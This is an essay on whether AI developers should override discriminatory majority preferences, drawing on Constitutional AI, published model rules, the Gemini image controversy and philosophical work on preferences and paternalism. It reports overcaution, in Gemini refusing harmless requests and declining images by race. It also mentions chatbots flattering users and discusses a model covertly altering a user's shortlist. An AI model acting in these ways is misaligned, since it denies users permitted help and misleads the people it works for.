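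People give more varied answers when they can describe what they want in their own words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and most other values were each mentioned by fewer than a quarter of respondents. Some wanted limits on what the system would produce, and others rejected them. Many also distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do on request, which a choice between two answers cannot capture. The replies were brief and written without much thought, and two people classifying the same replies agreed only moderately. Still, the findings suggest that using a single reward model may impose one group's view of safeguards on questions where there is no majority.

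### How written principles override ratings

In 2022 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbots, introduced a method called Constitutional AI, which replaces some human ratings with a list of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and developers train the reward model on its choices.

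One principle might be that answers should not favour a candidate because of sex. In the example, the model comparing answers should then prefer one that calls Anna and Peter equally qualified to one that picks Peter. The 60 per cent of human raters who liked the answer that picked Peter would not affect that comparison, but they could still have some influence because Anthropic's original method continued to use human ratings to teach helpfulness.

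*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that principles make it easier for the public to understand and debate a model's values than "opaque choices by crowdworkers" do. But reading the principles does not show how well the model follows them. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how well a model trained on principles follows individual ones. It also cites earlier research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made models relatively harmless, but specific principles gave finer control. A rule about hiring is therefore probably safer than a general instruction to be fair.

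A model can also follow a rule against prejudice in what it says openly while stereotypes still affect its decisions. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested this in a 2024 study in *Nature*. They gave language models texts written in African American English or in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the writers. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to the writers of African American English and, in imaginary trials, were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death. Models trained on human feedback gave much more favourable answers when asked about Black people directly, but the training had not removed their prejudice about dialect. The study shows that developers have to test a model's decisions as well as its stated opinions, although the models it used are now several generations old and it does not show how large the problem is today.

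### What developers did with the public's suggestions

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public help write a constitution for a chatbot. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules and voted on each other's proposals (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The team combined and reworded the most widely supported proposals, then trained a model on the result.

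The team used software to sort the participants into two groups by how they voted. Each proposal's score was roughly the share who agreed in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other. Suppose one group contains 80 per cent of the participants. A proposal that 90 per cent of this group and 20 per cent of the smaller group accept has 76 per cent support overall, but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A proposal that 70 per cent of each group accept has less support overall, but scores 0.49.

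*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring method weakens the majority's power over a minority only if that minority votes differently enough to form its own group. Disabled people, for example, might vote like everyone else on most proposals and be outvoted on the few that concern disability.

The organisers also removed hateful proposals before anyone could vote on them. This was reasonable, but it left untested how the public would have voted on an openly discriminatory rule. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in a test of stereotypes about nine social characteristics, such as age and disability, and did about as well on language and mathematics. The participants' principles may have caused the improvement, but the filtering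 and rewording may have contributed.

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 requests and explained their choices. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, and compared its rankings with the participants'.

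The participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time, and agreement was particularly high on fairness. This is weaker evidence of public support for the rules than it seems, because the participants never read them. Also, if OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI acknowledged that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules.

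OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which reproduces OpenAI's lists of changes, gives three examples of what happened when the public disagreed with the company.

| What participants favoured | OpenAI's response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted as a clearer rule, with the ban on exploiting people's characteristics kept | It clarified the existing rule |
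| More political content tailored to particular people | Declined | It could enable individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | The company needed better safeguards |

OpenAI had warned that a suggestion was less likely to succeed if it conflicted with one of the higher-ranking rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the ban on targeted political manipulation among the highest. The company also argued that participants had judged each answer in isolation, so they had no reason to consider what would happen if millions of people used the same capability. This is a fair reason not to treat their rankings as endorsement of a general rule. But OpenAI could have explained the risk and asked them again. It did not check its final proposals with the participants.

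None of the three disputes was about discrimination. OpenAI explained in a follow-up post that the requests did cover the Spec's rule on fairness, but neither company reported rejecting a popular proposal as discriminatory. These projects therefore show how developers handle disagreement with the public in general, but not what they would do if most participants wanted a prejudiced answer.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules require

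Under the "Uphold fairness" rule in OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, models were not to favour people because of protected traits unless the law or the context justified it. OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address.

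OpenAI still sets the boundaries for its models, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Businesses that build on the models can give instructions within those boundaries, and users can give instructions within the limits set by both. One of the five values, care, includes attending to the people affected by an answer, which is a reason to consider job applicants as well as the employer using the model. But care also includes following relevant social and professional norms, and these two parts could conflict in a profession that has long preferred men.

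The revised Spec limits how far a model may go in correcting its user. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how users might respond to new information or further thought, and can raise these points, but it should not treat its prediction as their decision. If an employer asks for a shortlist of men, the model might remind him of the law and of the candidates he would miss, but it could not quietly add women on the theory that he would approve if he thought about it. It can openly decline an illegal request, since the Spec's highest-ranking rules now put more emphasis on not breaking the law.

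Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A lawful but discriminatory request would be one such case.

Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment and character than on rules, but it sets some limits on the businesses that use Claude in their products. Claude should not help a business act illegally against users, even if instructed to, and the constitution's examples include illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics. This protects someone who applies for a loan through a Claude chatbot, but it does not directly protect job applicants whose applications an employer feeds into Claude, because they are not users. Claude must instead consider these applicants under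 a broader list of values that includes fairness, equality and the protection of vulnerable groups, along with people's freedom to make their own choices.

The explicit ban covers only illegal discrimination. In the United States, an employer who asks Claude to reject applicants by race is breaking federal law, but whether a car insurer can legally base prices on sex depends on the state.

### A fixed floor under everyone's preferences

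Kazeev and Phan want developers to train models for competence instead of aggregated preferences, and to treat accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints. Under their proposal, a model could not violate a constraint to give a more useful answer, and it would decline if no answer satisfied all three. Within these constraints, it would adapt to its users, both in small matters such as language and date formats and in real disagreements such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

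They argue that developers already override popular preferences by training chatbots not to flatter people. Users say they want honesty but reward agreement, so correcting for flattery gives them what they say they want. Kazeev and Phan similarly describe the floor as the values people aspire to rather than the ones they show in their behavior.

Popular prejudice is harder to fit into this argument, because many people endorse it when asked. Kazeev and Phan report surveys in which majorities across much of the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa reject homosexuality. In one set of surveys in Arab countries, acceptance ranged from 5 to 26 per cent. Kazeev and Phan put the combined population with such majorities at well over two billion adults. If this total includes everyone in those countries, it also counts the people who disagree. Even two billion would be only about a third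 of the world's adults, so the total is evidence of many local majorities rather than a global one. Sixty-seven countries still criminalise consensual same-sex relations.

Their other main example is corporal punishment. About 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe that a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, though in some countries most adults do. In a given month, about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline, so the practice is far more common than the belief that it is necessary. Corporal punishment at home remains lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. Kazeev and Phan object to it mainly because it harms children. It could also count as age discrimination, since the laws that allow it generally forbid hitting adults.

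Some of their evidence concerns behaviour that people report rather than approve of. Roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections, but someone who had lost a job this way could say so without approving of it. Fewer than half of Iraqi and Lebanese respondents consider taking a bribe "never justifiable", which is better evidence of what people accept.

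Kazeev and Phan say that a model faithful to local opinion would have to either endorse such views or override them. They say their floor would keep the model from endorsing domestic violence or caste segregation. The following requests test this in cases where the conduct is lawful.

| Lawful request | What the floor would rule out | What it would seem to allow |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer wants car insurance prices based on sex | Invented accident statistics | Charging men more |
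| A landlord wants an advertisement that excludes same-sex couples | False claims about such couples | Writing the advertisement |
| A family wants a bride of its own caste | Misleading her about the family | Filtering candidates by caste |
| A parent wants advice on smacking a child | Saying that smacking is harmless | Explaining how to do it |

Requiring accuracy rules out some prejudice, such as the claim that same-sex attraction is a disease. Requiring honesty may rule out omitting same-sex couples from an answer just to please the audience, because Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty covers strategic omissions. But the landlord's request contains no factual claim, so requiring accuracy doesn't rule it out. It also doesn't prevent discrimination based on true averages, which the insurers defended in court.

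Being competent may even lead an assistant to discriminate, because the user's goal determines what counts as a good result. Pan Am wanted flight attendants whom passengers would find reassuring, so a competent assistant might have recommended hiring only women before the courts ruled against the airline.

Lawfulness means that rules apply predictably and uniformly, whatever their content. A discriminatory law can meet that standard if officials enforce it consistently. Kazeev and Phan say models need not carry out every lawful request or obey every statute, and they would keep safety limits on lawful but harmful answers. Those limits might cover the landlord and the parent, but they come from a judgment about harm, which is not one of the four parts of the floor.

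The proposal is also inconsistent about values such as gender roles. Kazeev and Phan exclude them from the floor because no external benchmark shows who is right. Elsewhere they say a model should adapt to its users when no such benchmark exists and neither side violates the floor. By that test, a model should accommodate a lawful preference for women to stay at home. Yet they also object that a system that reproduces each population's view of gender roles only "gives bias a menu".

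They could solve the problem by adding non-discrimination to the floor. International human rights law might supply a published standard, and they note that other researchers have used it to set limits on pluralism. They would then need a moral argument, not just one based on accuracy and competence, for why that standard should prevail over local law and opinion.

### Negotiated standards and pluralism

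Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer this question separately for each kind of system. They think an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in that role could agree to. A hiring assistant would follow the standards of a good recruiter, whatever a particular employer preferred.

This approach is contractualist, meaning that it justifies rules by what people could agree to rather than by the total satisfaction they produce. It gives the person who loses most from a rule a way to object. A hundred employers may each slightly prefer a tool that screens out older applicants, and added together, their preferences could outweigh one applicant's loss. Under a contractualist test, the applicant can ask why anyone in their position should accept being turned away for a reason unrelated to the work. This objection is just as strong where age discrimination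 is legal, so the proposal can address lawful discrimination, which Kazeev and Phan's floor mostly does not.

Kazeev and Phan reply that the negotiators may be prejudiced too. If most of them favour discrimination, the procedure could give their prejudice official approval. The danger is greatest for people who cannot safely take part, such as gay people in a country that would imprison them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that they do not have in mind an agreement that excludes the people it harms. But then someone must decide who has to be present and which objections are reasonable, and will need moral standards that the negotiation has not produced.

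Supporters of pluralistic alignment worry more about a developer imposing one set of values on everyone. Kazeev and Phan describe three versions, in which a model presents the range of reasonable views on a question, gives each view as often as people in a population hold it, or adopts a particular perspective when asked. The case for pluralistic alignment is strong where people disagree about something like the duties of adult children to their parents, because a single answer would make one culture's view look like the correct one.

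Reproducing each view at its local frequency would be the worst version of pluralism for someone in an unpopular minority. If 90 per cent of a country rejected homosexuality, a gay teenager there would get a hostile answer nine times out of ten. A model that adapted to the individual could support the teenager despite local opinion. It could also support the prejudices of the teenager's father, so it would still need limits on what it would help him do. Prominent pluralists accept such limits, including the exclusion of hateful answers. They therefore disagree with Kazeev and Phan mainly about how much the limits should cover and whether they should come first.

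### Google's Gemini image generator

A correction can also produce results that almost nobody wants. In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of America's founding fathers and of German soldiers from the Second World War, and some of the pictures showed them as Black or Asian. Some users also reported that Gemini refused to show white people but accepted similar requests for other groups. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people weeks after launching the feature.

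Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, explained the next day that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become much more cautious than intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

Google had a sensible reason for the first change. Image generators learn from pictures that over-represent some groups, so a request for a doctor may nearly always produce a white man. Raghavan argued that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably wants some variety, but that a request for a white veterinarian or a particular historical scene should be followed as written.

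Google mistakenly applied a correction for open-ended requests to requests that already determined who should be shown. Kazeev and Phan's accuracy rule would have caught the error in the images of soldiers, though it would not determine what a doctor should look like when the request doesn't specify. The refusals were a different kind of failure. If Gemini declined to draw a white couple but would draw a Black one, it was treating people differently by race, which a correction is supposed to prevent. Google could have found both problems by testing the same request with different groups and in different historical settings.

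No survey had shown that people wanted only white doctors, so Gemini is not a clear case of overriding a popular preference. But critics could cite it as an example of a developer's values distorting a product.

### The charge that developers impose their politics

This charge rests on more than Gemini. Kazeev and Phan themselves say that developers can now train a model to share the values of a Silicon Valley techno-optimist or a religious traditionalist, so a chatbot's values are partly somebody's decision. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite the researcher Kush Varshney's argument that developers present their own unrepresentative values as universal. A company may sincerely believe it is removing prejudice when it is taking a side in a current political dispute, such as the one over affirmative action or transgender athletes.

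In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 language models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left on a majority of the questions. The study measured how people perceived the answers, so it cannot show whether the slant came from the documents, the raters or the company's principles, and it does not show that rules against discrimination were responsible.

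President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" a threat to reliable AI and cites historical pictures like Gemini's as an example of what to avoid. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into these models' answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

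In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these requirements into their contracts, obtain basic documentation about the models, and update their procedures by March 2026. The order covers only government purchases, so it does not directly forbid a company from selling a different model to other customers. A developer that wants government business may still prefer to maintain one version.

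The order does not require chatbots to go along with popular prejudice. It counts discrimination by race or sex among the things it opposes, and federal law already forbids most such discrimination in hiring, so a chatbot could refuse to rank applicants by sex and still comply. The order is more likely to conflict with corrections based on ideas it rejects, such as unconscious bias or systemic racism. A developer who wanted to correct the kind of dialect prejudice Hofmann and colleagues found might have to argue that the correction makes the model more accurate rather than that it makes society fairer.

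The exception for judgments that users can readily see is also a reason to prefer published rules to hidden adjustments. People who disagree with a written rule on fairness can at least find it and object, whereas Gemini's users learned about Google's tuning from the pictures the model generated.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction". The company tested its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. It looked for answers in which the model expressed political opinions as its own, covered one side more fully, dismissed or inflamed the user's view, or refused to engage without good reason. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed political bias, though emotionally charged questions produced more bias.

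OpenAI wrote the definition, built the test and used its own model to grade the answers, so critics who distrust the company's judgment have little reason to accept the result. The test also only measures how a chatbot discusses politics, so it would not detect a model that gave balanced answers about discrimination and then recommended Peter.

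## Reasons to discount a preference, and the charge of paternalism

A developer who trains a chatbot not to recommend Peter over Anna gives no weight to what 60 per cent of its raters preferred. Developers collect ratings because they think people's preferences matter, so they need to justify disregarding this one. Utilitarians, who judge a policy by the total satisfaction it produces, have long faced the same problem. Some concluded that even a theory based on preferences should exclude certain kinds.

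The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of a small minority whose mere presence upsets a prejudiced majority. If everyone's satisfaction counts, removing the minority could increase the total. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that hatred strong enough to produce such results exists only in fantastic examples. But Chang (2000) points out in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that weaker hatred is enough if many people share it. Suppose that removal would take 1,000 units of satisfaction from each of 100 people and give 0.1 to each member of the majority. Removal would increase total satisfaction once the majority exceeded a million.

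A popular AI system can have far more users than that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even researchers who want to align AI with human preferences consider antisocial preferences one of the difficulties.

### Harsanyi on malice

The economist John Harsanyi thought a person's own preferences were the final standard for what is good for that person, but he screened preferences twice before counting them. He first replaced people's "manifest" preferences, which they show in their behaviour, with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He then excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when these were true preferences.

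Harsanyi excluded spiteful preferences because, he argued, utilitarians try to satisfy other people's preferences out of goodwill. No amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi thought that a spiteful person still belongs to the moral community and that his other preferences still count, but that the hostile part of his personality "has no claim for a hearing".

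This argument deals with the hatred in Williams's example, but many discriminatory preferences involve no hatred. Most people who want a car to save the child probably bear no ill will towards the old, and Pan Am's passengers could prefer stewardesses without disliking men.

Harsanyi's correction for mistakes might apply to some of these preferences. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he describes how people acquire likes and dislikes without noticing. Someone who had a bad teacher may resent a stranger many years later because the stranger has a similar accent, which Harsanyi thought obviously made no sense. An employer could come to dislike applicants with a certain accent in the same way. A developer might then ignore the dislike, reasoning that the employer would drop it if he understood where it came from. But this replaces the employer's view of what he wants with the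 developer's, so, unlike the argument about malice, it invites the charge of paternalism.

### Dworkin on double counting

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion in his 1977 book *Taking Rights Seriously*. He distinguished personal preferences, about what a person gets for himself, from external preferences, about what other people get. In his example of a law school that excludes black applicants, a white applicant might support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference. He might also support it out of contempt for black people, which is an external preference.

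Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. People's chances of getting something they need would then depend partly on how much others like or respect them.

Suppose a town has 10 flats to let, and 10 locals and 10 immigrants have applied. The immigrants live in worse conditions, so a flat is worth 8 units of satisfaction to each of them and 6 to each local. Another 50 residents already have homes, but each would get 0.5 units from seeing all the flats go to locals. Another 40 would each get 0.5 units from seeing the flats go to the people who need them most.

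| Preferences counted | Total if locals get the flats | Total if immigrants get the flats |
|---|---|---|
| The applicants' own | 60 | 80 |
| Also those of the 50 who favour locals | 85 | 80 |
| Also those of the 40 who favour the neediest | 85 | 100 |

If the town counts only the applicants' own preferences, the immigrants get the flats because they would gain more. Adding the preferences of the 50 residents who favour locals reverses the result, although none of these residents needs a flat. Each local applicant now counts for 8.5 units, 6 from his own preference and 2.5 from his supporters.

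The town could give the supporters' preferences half weight, which would reduce the locals' total to 72.5. But if the number of supporters doubled, the total would return to 85. Chang therefore argues for excluding such preferences completely.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring external preferences looks more like undercounting, because the town would be disregarding something the 50 residents care about. Dworkin later explained that "double counting" was only a summary of his argument, which was about consistency. Utilitarians give everyone's preferences equal weight, but a Nazi wants Jews' preferences to have less weight because they are Jews. Dworkin thought that a utilitarian could not be neutral towards this wish, because it contradicts the principle that gives the Nazi's own preferences weight.

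According to Chang, a utilitarian can believe that a political view is false and still count the satisfaction of the people who hold it, so counting the Nazi's wish wouldn't strictly be a contradiction. But the right policy would then depend on how popular the false view was. The immigrants in the example would lose their flats because enough of their neighbours believed they deserved less, even if the official adding up the totals thought the neighbours were wrong.

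### Generous preferences and unclear cases

External preferences can also be generous. When the town counts the preferences of the 40 residents who favour the neediest, the immigrants get the flats after all, so excluding these preferences along with the prejudiced ones may seem perverse.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng would exclude both, because he thinks social evaluation should ignore people's concern for the welfare of others. The 8 units that each immigrant would gain already reflect their greater need, so the town can reach the right answer without consulting anyone who is merely sympathetic. Relying on sympathy is also risky for the immigrants, because once the town counts the 50 who favour locals, the immigrants need more than ten sympathetic residents to win.

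Chang adds that kindness is often partial. A white man may wish black people well but take more pleasure in the success of other white people. A town that excluded only hostile preferences would still count this favouritism. But someone who wants every family to have a decent home denies nobody equal concern, so the only reason to exclude that wish is the worry about counting the same need more than once.

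Personal preferences can also be hard to distinguish from external ones. Dworkin did not define the "goods" that personal preferences are about, and Chang observes that if those goods include the satisfaction of seeing other people do badly, every external preference becomes personal.

Even when clearly defined, the distinction between personal and external preferences doesn't separate discriminatory preferences from acceptable ones. The white applicant who wants less competition has a personal preference for segregation. Pan Am's passengers also had a personal preference, because it concerned who would look after them. But almost all the preferences in the kidney survey were external, because people were choosing between strangers. Dworkin's argument would exclude their preference for healthier patients as well as their preference for younger ones.

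The kidney researchers could reply that they were asking people what a fair policy would be, not measuring how much satisfaction the result would give them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise complain that developers confuse people's judgments about a particular standard with their overall preferences. This reply answers Dworkin's objection, but if the survey responses are opinions about fairness, they can be mistaken even when a large majority shares them.

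Dworkin would also have excluded personal preferences that depend on external ones. He might have said, for example, that some passengers preferred stewardesses only because they thought serving was women's work. Chang thinks this goes too far. Some people recycle because of their political convictions, and a planner who ignored the satisfaction they get from it would have a reason to make them stop. Chang would count people's moral views only when they concern their own lives, not how others should live. A planner could then count people's preference not to encounter pornography in public, but not their wish to stop others from looking at it in private.

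Chang's version is more respectful of people's convictions, but it also means that the passengers' preference counts again. Anyone who wants to override that preference must show how it harms other people, such as the men Pan Am turned away.

### Goodin on laundering preferences

Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, looks for reasons to exclude a preference in the person's other preferences. He thinks that how people rank the options is too little information for a theory of social choice, which should also consider why people want what they want and what else they want. He gives five grounds for setting a preference aside.

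1. The choice misrepresents the preference, for instance because the person lacked information.
2. People would give up their wish to meddle in others' lives if everyone else did the same.
3. The person wishes they did not have the preference.
4. The preference conflicts with a more basic one that the person has not acknowledged. Goodin's example is a driver who won't wear a seat belt, although all his other plans depend on staying healthy.
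5. The reason for counting preferences at all is sympathy for people, so it cannot justify counting a wish to hurt them. This is Harsanyi's argument.

Several of these grounds apply to the preferences recorded by the Moral Machine. Its forced choices between men and women misrepresented what many people wanted. Users who rejected social status as a factor on the sliders may also have wished they lacked the preference their crash choices revealed.

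Goodin also thinks that people launder their own preferences when they make decisions together. He cites anthropologists who studied village meetings in Thailand. Villagers often voted on public works very differently from how they had said they would, because the good of the community became more important to them during the discussion. A developer might therefore get less prejudiced feedback by asking people to agree on a rule than by asking each of them to rate answers alone. But this would not help much if the participants had already thought about their prejudice and stood by it. Goodin accepts that policy-makers would have to deal with such "principled malevolence" themselves.

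He preferred to remove preferences before anyone counts them, rather than only block bad results afterwards. The town in the example insults the immigrants by adding its residents' contempt to the total, even if a law then stops it from acting on that total. Dworkin relied on rights that block results, because votes don't reveal how much of a preference is external. The kidney researchers filtered the inputs by leaving out race, while Germany's ban on personal features blocks results. Blocking results has the practical advantage that nobody has to examine other people's motives.

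With either method, someone must decide which preferences are prejudiced. Harsanyi noted that an earlier philosopher, Leonard Nelson, had wanted to count only legitimate interests but gave no clear way to identify them, and Harsanyi himself left the problem for another occasion. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that Harsanyi's other screening, which removes choices made rashly or in strong excitement, is inconsistent with the rest of the theory and potentially hostile to individual freedom.

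One reply is that counting every preference is also a decision, and in the example it would mean that the immigrants lose their flats. Another is that excluding a preference from a calculation takes away very little freedom, since the residents who favour locals can still hold their opinion, argue for it and vote on it. Dworkin's distinction also limits an official's power to exclude preferences, because it depends on what a preference is about and not on whether the official finds it distasteful. This limit is weaker once the official has to work out which seemingly personal preferences depend on external ones.

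### When correction is paternalistic

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. A person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Mill's harm principle therefore allows a hiring tool to refuse to rank applicants by sex. The employer may resent the refusal, but it is meant to protect the applicants, so the developer need not claim to know what is good for the employer.

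Modern definitions support this conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* says that A acts paternalistically towards B if A interferes with B's liberty or autonomy, without B's consent, and only because A believes this will benefit B. The hiring tool does not meet the last condition. Its developer may also believe that employers who ignore sex hire better people. But if the developer would still refuse when discrimination made the employer richer, the employer's own good is not the reason for the refusal.

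A correction can avoid paternalism and still be unjustified. Mill accepted that people who fail a competitive examination have no right to be protected from that loss, so a developer who relies on the harm principle must explain why losing a job because of one's sex is different from losing it to someone better qualified.

The harm principle is also harder to apply when the people at risk accept the risk. If an 80-year-old woman sincerely wants cars to save a child instead of her, a rule meant only to protect people like her would override her judgment about her own life. The rule would restrict carmakers, but it would be paternalistic towards her, just as a ban on making cigarettes is paternalistic towards smokers who know the dangers. It would not be paternalistic towards other old people who never agreed to the extra risk, and a car cannot distinguish them from those who did.

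Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, explains why people resent paternalism even when it benefits them. Paternalists suppose they can make wiser decisions than the people they act for. They treat adults as parents treat children, which is disrespectful even if the decision turns out well.

This disrespect is most obvious when a choice mainly affects the person who makes it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for career suggestions but tells it to leave out engineering, which she considers a man's job. Her prejudice may limit her own life, but it doesn't stop anyone else from becoming an engineer. A developer who made the chatbot include engineering anyway, for her sake, would treat her as unable to decide what to do with her life.

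Mill would allow a milder intervention. He thought it acceptable to stop a man who was about to walk onto a damaged bridge and find out whether he knew about the danger. The chatbot could similarly tell the woman how many engineers are women and what they earn, then do as she asks. This would correct her if she thought that no firm would hire her, but she would have no factual mistake to correct if she simply didn't want to be the only woman in an office.

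The charge of paternalism also applies when developers try to improve their users' morals. A chatbot that lectures an employer on sexism to make him a better person is engaged in moral paternalism, to use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term. Mill's objection to restricting people for their own good, "physical or moral", covers this. If a developer instead refuses the employer's request simply because discrimination is wrong, that isn't paternalistic, since the aim is not to improve his character. But Mill would not have accepted the wrongness of conduct as a reason for restricting anyone's freedom unless the conduct also harmed someone. Briefly explaining a refusal differs from both lecturing and refusing, because it gives the employer information and leaves him to decide what to think.

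Hidden steering can be paternalistic even if users keep all their options. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's early essay *Paternalism*, which starts from Mill's principle, defines paternalism as interference with a person's liberty of action. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that includes interference with a person's decision-making. This would cover some nudges, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define as changes in how options are presented that predictably affect behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing incentives. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is an example.

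Suppose a dating app secretly moves people of other races up each user's list. This is paternalistic if the designers do it because they think users will be happier, but not if they do it to help people whom users overlook. Even then, users could object to the deception, as they could to a chatbot that quietly adds women to a shortlist. The app could avoid both complaints by telling users how it orders the list and letting them change the order.

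Some arguments for discounting preferences are more open to the charge of paternalism than others. Harsanyi's appeal to true preferences and several of Goodin's grounds depend on knowing what a person would want on reflection. Goodin admitted that this was a kind of paternalism, but a gentle one, because it relies on the person's own preferences and disregards a demand without forcing anyone to do anything. Dworkin's argument and Harsanyi's argument about malice depend instead on what other people are owed. A developer can more easily defend refusing to count employers' prejudice than claiming to give employers what they would really want, though the refusal may sound less respectful. Refusing requires no claim to understand employers' minds better than they do.

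### Rankings, intimate care, advice and fiction

When a user asks an AI system to rank other people for a job, a flat or a kidney, a correction will rarely be paternalistic, because a discriminatory ranking mostly harms the people being ranked. This is true even if the user's preference is personal in Dworkin's sense, like that of an employer who wants to please prejudiced customers. A harder case is a grandmother who asks for a will that leaves everything to her grandsons. Refusing for the granddaughters' sake would not be paternalistic, but the money is hers, and if the granddaughters have no right to it, the harm principle gives little support for refusing. The assistant could ask whether she meant to leave them out, then draft the will.

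A request about intimate care concerns the user's own body as well as the carer's work. Suppose a care home uses software to assign staff, and a resident asks for a woman to wash her. If the home refuses because men wash people just as well and getting used to them would do her good, it is treating her embarrassment as a mistake it knows how to correct. If it refuses because male staff are losing shifts, it is protecting them, but it must still weigh their loss against her privacy, which courts have accepted as a reason for matching carers by sex.

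A resident who refuses black carers also has a preference about her own body, so Chang's distinction would not exclude it. The reason to override it is its effect on the staff. The home can therefore refuse her request without claiming that she would be happier with a black carer. If it deliberately sent her one to try to cure her prejudice, that would be moral paternalism, and it would harm the resident and probably the carer too.

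Requests for advice vary more in whom they affect. A father who asks how to persuade his daughter to leave school because he thinks girls don't need an education is asking for help with a decision that will mainly affect her, so an assistant can decline for her sake. A man who asks whether he would be happier marrying within his caste is mainly asking about his own life. The women he rules out may feel insulted, but none of them has a right to marry him. An assistant can question his assumptions and give him relevant facts, but if it hid the arguments for marrying within his caste to make him less prejudiced, it would be deciding for him.

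With fiction, there may be nobody to protect. If a novelist asks for a speech by a racist landlord, the speech depicts prejudice without putting it into practice. A developer who blocked it to protect the novelist's moral character would be a moral paternalist. Blocking it to protect readers or the people it insults would not be paternalistic towards the novelist, but the developer would need evidence that such speeches do harm, which would be hard to find for a draft that only its author will read. The developer would have a stronger case for blocking the speech if the user planned to publish it as a real landlord's advice.

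These judgments assume an adult user. Mill reversed the burden of proof for children, so a developer whose chatbot talks to a 10-year-old may correct a prejudice for the child's own good, as a teacher would.

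## Who may override a majority

A developer who refuses to rank job applicants by sex may be protecting the applicants, so the refusal is not necessarily paternalistic. But employers who wanted the ranking can still ask what gives the developer the right to decide.

### A few designers against millions of people

Millions of people used the Moral Machine, and on average they strongly favoured sparing the young over the old. A carmaker that ignores age replaces their judgment with that of a few unelected engineers and lawyers. These employees know more about cars than the public does, but that doesn't help them decide whether a child should take priority over a pensioner. If they are wrong, their mistake affects every car the company sells.

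Moral philosophers have more relevant training, but Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, doubt that philosophers should have the final say. Relying on them risks replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Ethical theories rely on intuitions, and philosophers' intuitions may reflect unusual backgrounds and personalities. The wording of a dilemma can sway philosophers too. Philosophers also disagree, so a policymaker can choose one who shares his prejudices.

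Majorities have been badly wrong. Savulescu and colleagues point out that beliefs in the subordinate role of women and the superiority of white people were once very widely held. They think a preference for saving one's own ethnic group should not influence policy, however strong it is.

Leaving popular preferences uncorrected doesn't put the public in charge either. Kazeev and Phan argue in *Position* that a model trained on ratings follows the preferences of whichever people the developer could afford to recruit. This weakens the complaint that a correction overrides the public, but it doesn't give the designers any authority, because they are even fewer than the raters and can't speak for everyone either.

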